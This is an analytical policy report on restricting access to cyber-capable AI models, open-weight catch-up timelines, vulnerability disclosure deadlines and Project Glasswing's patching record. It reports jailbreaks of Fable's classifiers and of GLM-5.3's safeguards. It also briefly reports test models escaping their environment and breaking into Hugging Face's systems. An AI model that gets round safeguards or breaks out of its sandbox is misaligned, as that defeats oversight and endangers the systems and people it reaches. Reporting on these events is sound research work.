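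Some of those left out got help later. In June, Anthropic added power, water and healthcare organisations to Glasswing and acknowledged that its first group had not represented those industries well. Individuals got some of the same abilities in September and October, through Fable 5.1 and Anthropic's lowest tier of verified access. Through the Linux Foundation, Glasswing offered volunteer maintainers tools that, according to the foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing*, only organisations with large budgets had been able to use. The foundation later started Akrites, a joint project with companies such as Cisco and Citi to defend important open-source software.

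### Would access have helped them?

A hospital usually can't repair the software it runs, because the code belongs to a supplier. It therefore gains more if the supplier has the model than if the hospital does, as long as the hospital installs the supplier's fixes. Axios' *AI hacking era could hit hardest at state and local level* (2026) reports that many small towns, schools and utilities still struggle with basics such as knowing which devices they own, and would probably lack the staff and money to fix everything a model like Mythos found.

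Ee and Kraprayoon (2026), in *Beyond Glasswing*, call such places "trailing-edge organizations" and argue that they need working tools more than access to a model. For example, a US government health research programme is spending more than $40 million on tools that find and patch flaws in hospital systems. One of its teams is building simulated hospitals so engineers can test repairs without risking patients. Ee and Kraprayoon also want governments to fund engineers to work alongside staff at utilities and hospitals.

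Small firms have a better claim to direct access if they write their own software, though price is an obstacle. Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief, said Palo Alto Networks had spent about a million dollars running Mythos over its code. Finding flaws in their code would also address only part of the danger. According to Verizon figures reported in Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026), at least a fifth of cyber incidents in 2025 hit companies with fewer than 1,000 employees, and only about a quarter of those attacks exploited a vulnerability.

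The argument from numbers is strongest for people who write, maintain or test code, including independent researchers. For organisations that only run other people's software, the models' other defensive uses matter more. For instance, Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* reports that the UK's AISI used advanced models to check its own cloud systems for configuration mistakes at fairly low cost.

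### The June 2026 open letter

Two days after the Commerce Department's order of 12 June took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline, a group of security specialists published an open letter, "On Transparent AI Cyber Protections", to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. Stamos, now at the AI security startup Corridor, organised the letter. AI Village, which runs public events to test AI models' safeguards, helped draft it.

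SC Media's *100 plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access* counted 126 signers, including at least 26 current or former chief security officers and 21 chief executives. The signers included Joe Levy, who runs the security company Sophos; Abhishek Arya, who founded Google's service for fuzzing open-source code; and Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's head of responsible AI. Many signers sell security products or work for companies that do, so they had a commercial interest in the outcome as well as expertise.

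The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found ways past Fable's classifiers. The letter argued that this jailbreak only let Fable review code for flaws, which GPT-5.5, Anthropic's older models and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi 2.7 could also do. It described Mythos-class models as "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. It also warned that Chinese open-weight models were only months behind the best American ones, and that China's government probably had better models in private.

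The signers asked the government to lift the order. They wanted any future rules to be based on scientific tests and a democratic process, and to be enforced fairly. They also wanted the rules to give companies time to fix problems and to be no more restrictive than public safety required. AI Village's own statement, *On Fable and Export Controls*, adds that many independent and open-source developers who rely on AI coding tools are not US citizens.

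The letter slightly understated what the jailbreak achieved. In *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos* (Hendrix, 2026), Stamos said Amazon also got Fable to write proof-of-concept code, which demonstrates a flaw by triggering it. He said Amazon did not claim that Fable could search a huge program for hours and then build a complete chain of exploits, as Mythos could. He said Mythos was probably the best model for finding bugs and was especially good at writing working exploits.

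Zack Korman, co-founder of another AI security startup, objected that the letter's statements "contradict each other" and that most defenders couldn't use Mythos anyway. The letter's claims are in tension, because if other models can do the same work, defenders lose little when Fable goes offline. Its argument that the order was badly targeted is good, but its argument for giving everyone Mythos is much weaker.

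Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June, and the remaining restrictions ended four days later. He credited progress in the government's talks with Anthropic, so it isn't clear whether the letter made any difference.

### Does a gate mainly burden the honest?

The rule for checking users grants access when *p* < *B*/(*B* + *L*). The extra loss *L* is small if attackers can already get something nearly as good. If *L* is a tenth of the benefit *B*, the developer should refuse only applicants who are more than 91% likely to be attackers, so in practice it would refuse almost nobody.

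But *B* also counts only what defenders gain beyond what they could do with other models. If those models are equally available to attackers and defenders, *B* and *L* shrink together and the answer may not change. Supporters of general access therefore need to show that attackers can use these substitutes more easily than defenders can.

There is some evidence that limits on access can hold back defenders more than attackers. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, and a bank or a defence supplier may avoid them for fear of tampering or espionage. By mid-July the Trump administration was reportedly considering a ban on them, according to Aspen Digital. Criminals would probably ignore such a ban. Honest users also have more to lose than criminals if they break a developer's terms by trying to get past its safeguards.

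Still, attackers who have to use a less capable model are at some disadvantage. The case for restricting access is weakest for finding individual flaws, which many models can do, and stronger for building complete attacks, where the difference between models was larger. Stamos himself told Hendrix that rules should target only the ability to create full, usable exploit chains.

### Power over rivals and allies

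Lutnick's letter of 26 June shows how much power a list of approved organisations can give to whoever controls it. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* reports that he reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Canada's government had gained access to Mythos earlier that month, before the order cut off foreign nationals. *US foreign access ban on Anthropic models puts control over AI* (Rieger, 2026) reports that Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, called the order a "massive wake-up call". Cohere would benefit if customers left its American rivals, but a government that depends on a foreign model also has reason to worry.

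Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) warns that most governments and central banks could come to rely on American firms for their cybersecurity. A country could offer data or energy to an American or Chinese company in return for access, but that would not guarantee it the newest model in a crisis. Chatham House would rather countries in this position share warnings, build joint response teams and negotiate with the AI companies as a bloc. The French bank BNP Paribas and the AI company Mistral have started work on a European alternative, according to The Next Web.

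This worry also has a domestic version. Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) argues that access limits concentrate control in a few companies and agencies, and divert attention and money from repairing weak systems. The administration proposed cutting $700 million from its cybersecurity agency's 2027 budget while it was restricting models. But a government could limit access and still pay for repairs.

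Better rules would meet part of the objection. In *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, Krikorian, Mozilla's technology chief, asks for a published threshold, written reasons, a way to contest the decision and an independent check. Such rules would protect Anthropic and its American customers better than they would a German bank, which would still depend on US law and on whoever applied it. Opening the hosted model to everyone would not remove that dependence, since Fable 5 was already on general release when the order took it offline. A foreign defender needs the weights to have a model that the US government cannot switch off.

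### What open weights give defenders

An organisation with its own copy of a model can keep using it if the developer goes bankrupt, changes its terms or receives an export order. Stamos expected outages around the world if a widely used model such as Opus 4.8 suddenly disappeared, because most companies have no tested substitute. He cited the security engineer Niels Provos, who argued after the June order that companies would want an open-weight model as a backup.

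Local use also protects secrets, because a firm can search unreleased code or examine a break-in without sending the details to another company. Hugging Face, a large online library of AI models and data, needed a local model in July 2026, after models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Aspen Digital reports that when Hugging Face's investigators turned to leading commercial models, the safeguards blocked their requests for forensic analysis. The investigators instead ran the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 on their own machines.

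Verified access might have solved that problem if Hugging Face had arranged it beforehand. But Anthropic aims to decide on applications for its lowest tier within two days, which is a long time to wait with an intruder in the network.

Open weights also let outsiders study a model without the developer's permission. Researchers can measure what happens inside it, retrain it for defensive work and publish what they find. But the weights are numbers that nobody can read like source code, so inspection may miss a hidden behaviour. Running the largest models locally is also expensive. Stamos noted that GLM-5.2 won't run on normal home hardware, though several companies rent it out cheaply. A small firm that rents it is protected from an American cut-off but still has to send its code to someone else. Smaller models reduce the cost, and Cisco released a family of them in July for finding flaws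 in code.

### What publication cannot undo

Nobody can withdraw a private copy of a model or restrict what it answers, which makes it useful to defenders and dangerous in the hands of attackers. A developer can later relax restrictions that prove too tight, but if it publishes the weights and then learns that the model is more dangerous than its tests suggested, it can only warn people.

The attacker also needs only one flaw. If a company's systems contain 50 serious flaws and defenders have a 95% chance of finding and fixing each one, the chance that they fix all 50 is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. Giving every defender a better model raises the 95%, but an attacker with the same model is more likely to find any flaws that remain.

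Defenders have a comparable advantage once an attacker is inside, because they may need to notice only one step of the attack. If they had a 5% chance of spotting each of 32 steps, the number in AISI's first range, the intruder would finish unnoticed only about 19% of the time (0.95³²). Both calculations assume that the chances are independent. Detection also requires someone to be watching, and the defenders left off the lists often have no staff to do it.

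Krikorian argues that openness has consistently favoured defenders, who are more numerous and better coordinated. That may prove right over many years, but his best example supports restricting access. Firefox's developers fixed 271 bugs in a single release after being selected for early access to Mythos Preview. The game by Landolt and colleagues also counts against general access, because the attacker's lead grew when both sides got the better model at once.

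Even the Stimson Center accepts that a temporary restriction may have been right for the first model of this kind. General access to flaw-finding is easier to defend when the model is hosted, because the provider keeps control of it. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic drew a line between finding flaws and exploiting them, close to the one Stamos had proposed in June.

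## How soon others obtain the same capability

Supporters of staged release and supporters of general access both expect attackers to get equally capable models before long, but they disagree about whether the delay is long enough to justify holding a model back. On 2 June 2026 Anthropic forecast that many other companies would have models of Mythos Preview's class within 6 to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027, but the first of those models arrived sooner.

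### Weeks for closed rivals, months for open weights

OpenAI took less than a month to reach a level of hacking ability similar to Claude Mythos Preview's. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* lists OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview, both from April 2026, as two of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI has seen. That April, Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step attack on a simulated network, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*. By late July, four publicly released closed models had finished it, and the best succeeded in 6 or 7 of 10 attempts.

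OpenAI caught up but also restricted its models' hacking abilities, so attackers gained little. They benefit when an equally capable model has weak safeguards or downloadable weights.

In June the best open-weight model was GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. On 70 tasks that each test a single skill, AISI found it about as good as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On simulated networks it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI's estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag comes from these two results, but AISI trusts the network result less because it has only a few networks to test on. The lag had been 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, also found GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6 on cyber tasks.

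AISI warned that these figures could not predict when an open model would repeat the April jump. In July, Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, repeated part of it. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model finished The Last Ones once in ten attempts, but reached only step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. Given 41 known browser flaws to exploit, it never managed to run code of its choice, while the best models did so for 20 on average.

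Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company held back the weights for two weeks and let selected security partners use the model first. This staged release was much shorter than Anthropic's. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues wrote for Anthropic on 29 September, in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026), that models as capable as Mythos Preview "have now arrived".

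Outside tests suggest that this was slightly early. Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*, compared scores on a cyber index kept by the research group Epoch AI. GLM-5.3 matched the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier, which would be January or February, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. In Irregular's tests, GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 attack scenarios at least once, Irregular's best result for an open-weight model. But Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, notes that Irregular had seen the same progression in closed models starting with GPT-5.2, from December 2025.

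Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro is a clearer match. The company released it in October and published the weights in November. AISI found it comparable to Mythos 5, which dates from June, on three new simulated networks. One of these, Doing Life, is a small company network with antivirus software on every machine and cryptographically signed traffic. Kimi finished it in 3 of 10 attempts and Mythos 5 in 2 of 10, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Neither finished Zero Energy, the hardest network.

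Ten attempts per model are too few to rule out a large difference between the two. The 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 7% to 65% for Kimi and from about 3% to 56% for Mythos 5.

| Open-weight model | Test | Closed model or period it matched | Approximate lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | AISI's single-skill tasks | Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | AISI's simulated networks | Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Almost 7 months |
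| GLM-5.3, August 2026 | Epoch AI's cyber index | The best closed models of early 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, October 2026 (weights in November) | AISI's three new networks | Mythos 5, June 2026 | 4 months, or 5 counting to the weights |

Since Mythos 5 is slightly stronger than Mythos Preview, an open-weight model had probably matched Mythos Preview by November, about seven months after Mythos Preview was announced. If GLM-5.3 qualifies, it took just under five months. The first models arrived sooner than Anthropic forecast, since even Kimi's weights came out before December. But the forecast was about "many" companies, and these tests show only a few reaching that level.

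Some of Anthropic's partners had Mythos Preview several weeks before the announcement, which lengthens the defenders' actual head start, but attackers may also have had private models, which would shorten it. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that the Chinese security company 360 Technology said in June that it had its own equivalent of Mythos.

### The same lag can mean a bigger gap in skill

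Researchers often measure hacking ability by a time horizon, the length of task a model can complete, counted in the hours a human expert would need. If this horizon doubles every *D* months and open models are *L* months behind, the best closed model can handle tasks

2^(*L*/*D*)

times as long. In November 2025 AISI estimated that *D* was eight months, and by February 2026 it had cut this to 4.7, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. With a lag of six months, the ratio rises from about 1.7 to 2.4. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat even the faster trend.

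A separate study by Lyptus Research, which used 291 tasks, found that open models were about 5.7 months behind closed ones. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that the length of tasks models can handle has recently doubled in about the same time, so open models could handle tasks about half as long as closed models could. Defenders with the newest model therefore keep an advantage after an older one spreads, but this doesn't help a hospital whose unpatched server the older model can already break into.

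Attackers can also make up for a less reliable model by running it more often. If each attempt succeeds 30% of the time, the chance of at least one success in five independent attempts is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. Kimi K3.1 Pro's successful runs cost about $42 each (Faisal, 2026, *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*). On a real network, though, a failed attempt may alert someone.

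### What the tests gave the models in advance

Some researchers think that far weaker models could already do what Mythos Preview did. After Anthropic published examples of flaws the model had found, the security company AISLE showed small open models the code around some of them, and they recognised several. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that by June AISLE was claiming its own system beat Mythos in several tests. It adds that researchers can find many of these bugs without such a model.

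Recognising a flaw in a short piece of code is much easier than finding it in a whole operating system. In an invented example, a program has 10,000 functions, one of which contains a serious flaw. A model that flags 90% of flawed functions and 5% of sound ones will look excellent if a tester shows it only the flawed one. Run over the whole program, it will produce about 500 false alarms, which somebody has to check to find the real flaw. The same problem occurs in practice. *GLM-5.3* (2026), by the small Italian technology firm noze, cites a research paper in which 759 crashes led to only nine confirmed zero-days after people had sorted through them.

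That paper introduced CyberGym, the benchmark on which GLM-5.3 looked best. In its main task, the model gets the unpatched code and a description of the flaw, and must write an input that triggers it. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% against 83.8% for Mythos 5, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. On a test of writing exploits, it scored 54.4% against 78.0% for Mythos 5. So within about two months, GLM-5.3 matched Mythos 5 at confirming flaws that someone had described, but not at exploiting them.

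ExploitBench, the test on which Kimi K3 never managed to run its own code, also tells the model about the flaw in advance. A poor score is strong evidence of weakness because the model did not have to find the flaw itself. AISI's simulated networks help the model in other ways. In The Last Ones, for example, the model starts with a foothold in the network and has a planted route to follow.

Models may also pass some tests by remembering the original code. Irregular inserted flaws into open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Code memorised from training contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. A model that remembers the original program can find an inserted flaw by looking for what changed, but this won't help it find a flaw that has been there for 27 years. Irregular has seen closed models do this too, so memorisation doesn't necessarily inflate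 open models' results relative to those of closed models.

*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports the most realistic public test of an open model. GLM-5.3 received security fixes that Mozilla had published for its Firefox browser but not yet delivered to users. The model had up to 48 hours to work out what the fixes repaired and attack the current version. It succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October, for about $1,000 each. A user only had to open a web page for the attacker to read files on their computer.

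The fixes pointed GLM-5.3 to the flaws, so the experiment doesn't show that it could have found them unaided. But the attacks on the most recent versions also needed a separate, unpublished flaw to get past Firefox's other protections, which makes the result more impressive. Ament and colleagues had spent over $100,000 on preparation and testing, and a similar amount on Google's Chrome without a successful attack.

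### Building, copying and stealing models

A company can develop hacking ability without copying anyone. Z.ai attributes all of GLM-5.3's gains over GLM-5.2 to post-training, the further training done after a model has learned from a large body of text. Z.ai let the model practise hacking in controlled environments, according to Axios. Hacking is well suited to this kind of practice because a computer can check whether an exploit works and reward the model if it does. GLM-5.3 came out two months after GLM-5.2 and more than doubled its predecessor's scores on exploitation tests.

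A company can also train its model on a stronger model's answers, a technique called distillation. A White House memo of 23 April 2026 said that models distilled without permission "do not replicate the full performance of the original". Lebovic (2026) quoted the memo in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* and replied that this was no longer always true, citing the cyber skills of GLM-5.1, an earlier Z.ai model.

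On 8 September three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using it to build competing models. Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) that, in talks in July, Chinese officials had defended it as a standard technique. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

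If Chinese developers progress mainly through distillation, keeping a model from the public also slows them, because they have fewer answers to copy. If they rely mostly on their own training, the supply of chips matters more. GLM-5.3's rapid gains from practice fit the second account better, but Z.ai could also have trained it on another model's answers. Even if a developer blocked cyber requests, rivals could still copy its model's general coding and reasoning, which Carlini and colleagues consider the source of Mythos Preview's hacking skill.

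Anyone who stole a model's weights would immediately have the same capability. A closed model the size of GLM-5.3, which has about 700 billion weights, would fill 700 gigabytes at one byte per weight. A connection of 10 gigabits per second could copy it in a little over nine minutes. Limiting outgoing traffic to 10 megabits per second would stretch this to six and a half days and give the developer a better chance of noticing. No theft of a cyber-capable model's weights is publicly known, but an intelligence agency that had stolen them would keep it secret. The lags measured above are therefore better estimates for ordinary criminals than for the most capable governments.

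Once weights are public, legitimate businesses start to depend on them too. On 20 November the Republican chairs of two House committees reported that American companies were adopting Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, effective and easy to customise. According to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026), their examples included Airbnb and DoorDash. The chairs want to keep these models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and warned that removing them later would take years.

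### How long each restriction has to hold

Delaying others' access to a capability is worth less if little harm follows when they get it. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) recalls arguing, more than a month after GLM-5.3's weights came out, that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos had leaked in April. A wave of disclosures of critical vulnerabilities in widely used software, called "Black October", followed. Lambert still largely holds this view but is now nervous about it, and doubts that "fine" is the right word for the costly changes ahead. The disclosures don't show whether the view is right, because defenders also use AI to find flaws, and more disclosures may mean more repairs.

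GLM-5.3's safeguards were weak. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to bypass them in 64% to 100% of attempts, and Ament and colleagues never triggered a refusal. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai presented the model as a challenge to restricted access and argued that small security teams and open-source developers should have advanced defensive tools.

Staged release requires a lag of months before others obtain the same capability. The actual lag was five to seven months (roughly 20 to 30 weeks). The best head starts in the game by Landolt and colleagues were 12 to 24 weeks, so the lag was probably long enough in principle.

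Verified access can work with a shorter lag between restricted and open models, because approving each user can take only days. If open models are six months behind, a defender who waits two weeks for approval loses about 8% of that lead, and one who waits two days loses about 1%. The same checks can protect each new model as long as developers keep producing better ones. Restrictions on a particular model should loosen once attackers can download an equal one, because the restrictions then mostly inconvenience honest users.

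If open models are four to seven months behind, a 30-day government review uses up between a seventh and a quarter of that lag, a larger share than Anthropic's forecast implied. The review could still be worthwhile if officials find something that changes who gets the model first, but it would make little sense if open models were only two months behind.

Export controls on weights also protect little once a foreign developer has published an equal model. BIS can impose a control by letter within days, but if it spends a year writing a rule about a particular model, open-weight developers will probably have caught up before the rule takes effect. A rule based on capability could last longer if officials kept raising the threshold as open models improved. Chip controls, by contrast, are meant to lengthen the time others need to catch up.

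General access makes most sense for abilities that attackers can already get elsewhere. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic gave the public access to flaw-finding but not exploit-writing, which is consistent with this principle. The decision came within days of the scheduled release of GLM-5.3's weights, when GLM-5.3 was still well behind at writing exploits.

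## Whether defenders use the head start

Open-weight developers took about five to seven months to match Claude Mythos Preview. That delay protected only the machines that got a fix before it ended. Security researchers have argued for decades over a smaller version of this problem, which is how long to keep a single flaw secret while the software's maker repairs it.

### From full disclosure to deadlines

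The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) opened at Carnegie Mellon University in 1988, after a worm crippled thousands of computers on the early internet. At first, it kept reported flaws private until the software's maker had a fix, and some makers were slow to produce one. In 1993, impatient researchers began publishing flaws on a mailing list called Bugtraq, often with a working exploit. Supporters of this practice, called full disclosure, argued that attackers might already know about a flaw, that users could at least switch off the vulnerable program, and that embarrassed companies act faster. Software makers replied that publication helped attackers who hadn't known about the flaws.

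Coordinated disclosure with a deadline is a compromise. Since October 2000, CERT/CC has normally published a flaw 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch exists. Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for zero-days in widely used software, chose 90 days when it started in 2014. In 2021 the team began waiting 30 days after a fix before publishing, to give users time to install it. The international standard ISO/IEC 29147 describes how makers should receive reports and publish advisories, but sets no deadline.

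Willis (2025) announced that Project Zero would also publicly name the maker and product within about a week of reporting a flaw, without giving technical details. The aim was to help companies that build on other companies' code. For example, a chip maker may fix its driver long before the phone makers that use it pass the fix on to their users, and a phone maker that knows about the report can ask for the fix.

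Deadlines seem to speed up repairs. Google Project Zero (2019) explains that before it set a deadline, its researchers had let makers set the timing for over a decade, and many fixes took more than six months. By July 2025, makers had fixed 95.5% of 2,131 flaws within the deadline. Some of that speed came from makers who put Project Zero's reports ahead of other people's.

Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang provided more independent evidence in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010). They found that once a flaw became public, the software's vendor was nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. However, they measured the effect of publication, while a disclosure deadline relies on the threat of publication.

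### When a government holds the flaw

A US agency that finds a zero-day can tell the product's maker or keep the flaw secret for spying. Under the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, a board of officials from about ten departments and agencies makes that choice. They weigh the defensive benefit of a fix against intelligence, law enforcement, commercial and diplomatic interests. The current charter, which the White House published in November 2017, favours disclosure, and each year the board reconsiders the flaws it has kept. The government reported disclosing 39 flaws in the 2023 fiscal year, ten of them after reconsidering an earlier case, but it did not report how many it kept.

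Keeping a software flaw secret can go badly wrong. The NSA had used one in Windows for years before thieves obtained the agency's exploit. Microsoft released a patch on 14 March 2017, and the thieves published the exploit in April. Computer owners had 59 days to install the patch before the WannaCry worm used the exploit on 12 May to disable computers around the world, including in British hospitals.

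Since September 2021, China has required makers of network products to report a security flaw to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of learning about it. Researchers generally may not publish a flaw before the maker has a fix, or give details to foreign organisations other than the maker. This gives officials a steady supply of unrepaired flaws. Microsoft wrote in 2022 that the rule probably explained an increase in Chinese state hackers' use of zero-days, though its evidence was mainly the timing.

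Since 11 September 2026, the European Union has required manufacturers to report only those flaws that attackers are already exploiting, and to do so within 24 hours, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026). Because at least some attackers already know about these flaws, the reports give officials few secrets worth keeping.

### Shorter deadlines

AI has weakened the case for long waits. When many people run similar models over the same code, an attacker is more likely to find a flaw while the software's maker is still fixing it. A model can also work backwards from a patch, as Ament and colleagues showed with Firefox. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) describes Anil Madhavapeddy's similar argument that AI agents can build exploits from the clues open-source projects leave in public while preparing a fix.

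In *Policy and Disclosure*, Silvanovich (2026) treats the time between a patch and an exploit as roughly zero. Project Zero used to publish a flaw's details 30 days after the patch, which gave users time to install it. On 13 November it began publishing every flaw 90 days after the report. If a maker fixes a flaw on day 85, its users now have only five days to install the patch before the details come out, but if it fixes the flaw on day 10, they have 80.

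Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) announced bigger cuts three days later, citing a rising rate of rediscovery.

| Policy | Deadline for a fix | Publication of details if the fix is on time |
|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | 45 days | By the deadline |
| Project Zero, 2021 to November 2026 | 90 days | 30 days after the fix |
| Project Zero, since 13 November 2026 | 90 days, falling to 60 in February 2027 and 30 in January 2028 | At the deadline |
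| Anthropic, reports made before 2027 | 90 days | About 45 days after the fix |
| Anthropic, reports made from 1 January 2027 | 30 days for high and critical flaws, 45 for others | About 30 days after the fix |

Anthropic and Project Zero disagree about whether it helps to withhold details while people install a patch. If owners update 11% of unpatched machines each week, as Landolt and colleagues assumed, 39% will have the fix after 30 days and 53% after 45. Silvanovich replies that attackers can get the details from the patch anyway, so the secrecy gives users false comfort. She is probably right about skilled attackers with a good model, but a short wait may still hold back lazier ones.

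Makers warned Silvanovich that if the deadline were cut too quickly, they might fix the flaws Project Zero reported before more dangerous ones, or accept that they could never meet the deadline and stop trying. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* allows a 14-day extension if a maker is making progress, and more time for unusually difficult repairs.

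Google Project Zero originally defended disclosure deadlines by arguing that publishing unfixed flaws did little harm, because there were only a handful and turning a report into a working attack took a lot of skilled labour. That argument is also weaker now, because models can do much of that labour and Anthropic knows of thousands of unfixed flaws.

### What Glasswing fixed

Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard of the flaws its models have found in open-source software. Readers can compare its figures for 2 November with its May figures, which Coopersmith (2026) passed on to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*.

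| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Known to have a patch | 97 | 629 |

By November, outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of the candidates and judged 94% of them real. Maintainers had received 1,862 of those checked reports, plus 3,225 that Anthropic sent without the outside check, sometimes because maintainers asked for them. So several thousand confirmed findings had not reached maintainers, and no deadline applies to a flaw until someone reports it. Some of these findings were duplicates, but Anthropic says it lacks the capacity to report many of the others.

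Between the two dates, the number of reports grew by about 149 a week and the number of patches by about 23. At that rate, maintainers would need nearly four years to patch the remaining 4,458 reported flaws, even if Anthropic sent no more. This estimate is too pessimistic because some of the unchecked reports will be wrong, maintainers sometimes fix flaws without announcing it, and many reports were recent. Anthropic also cut its November totals after finding that many reports were duplicates (*About this dashboard*, 2026).

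Even so, only 12% of the reported flaws had a known patch by early November, when Mythos Preview had been public knowledge for 30 weeks and an open-weight model was about to match it. If half of the affected machines had installed those patches, defenders would have removed about 6% of the exposure from these flaws. The one-half figure is a guess because the dashboard does not track installation.

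Companies repairing their own software did much better. In the first weeks, Glasswing's partners found more than 10,000 flaws rated high or critical. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious, and Palo Alto Networks put out a release with over five times its usual number of patches. Anthropic did not report how many of the 10,000 flaws the partners had fixed. But in three weeks, customers of its Claude Security product patched over 2,100 flaws, more than 20 times the number of patches open-source maintainers had produced from Anthropic's reports by then. The customers used Opus 4.7, which was already on general sale. Unlike the volunteers, they had control of the code and paid staff to change it.

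The programme's secrecy also hindered defenders at first. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic required partners to keep their findings inside Glasswing until May, when new terms let them share flaws and tools with maintainers, regulators and the public.

Outsiders doubted the numbers. In June, Schneier complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it. In September, Garrity checked the public record for *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) and found 202 flaws marked as fixed, compared with the 421 patches reported on the dashboard. Among flaws that both Claude and maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers agreed for only 51.3%. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, but anyone can check his calculations.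 If the maintainers' ratings are right, the unpatched flaws are less dangerous on average than Anthropic's early figures implied.

Garrity also found 18 flaws that maintainers had fixed before Anthropic reported them. VulnCheck describes another case, in which the security company AISLE found and fixed a flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, well before Anthropic's report. These overlaps between defenders did no harm, but an attacker who found one of the flaws before it was reported would have kept it secret.

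### The slowest step

Human review of candidate flaws limits how fast Anthropic can work, as the company says, but maintainers are falling further behind. In May some of them asked Anthropic to slow down, although serious flaws took only two weeks to patch on average. That average presumably includes only flaws that already had patches.

At curl, each vulnerability report takes hours to days to assess, while fixing a confirmed flaw is usually quick, according to *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026). Someone has to work out whether the bug is a security problem at all, and better reports take longer because nobody can dismiss them at a glance. Many reports are duplicates from people running the same tools, and few come with a fix. Curl stopped paying bounties on 1 February to discourage worthless AI-written reports, but a large volume of good ones followed.

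The slowest measured step is therefore deciding what a finding means and whether to change the code, which is the maintainers' job. Volunteers do much of that work. *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) describes a Linux Foundation survey in which maintainers of large projects ranked burnout as their top concern.

Others can do some of the assessment before reports reach maintainers. Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, describe a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects. In August Anthropic set aside $35 million for open-source security, but it came as credits for using Claude, which helps less because Claude can draft patches but can't give volunteers more free time. Akrites, the Linux Foundation's joint project, comes closer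 to meeting that need by giving important projects a shared team to respond to reports.

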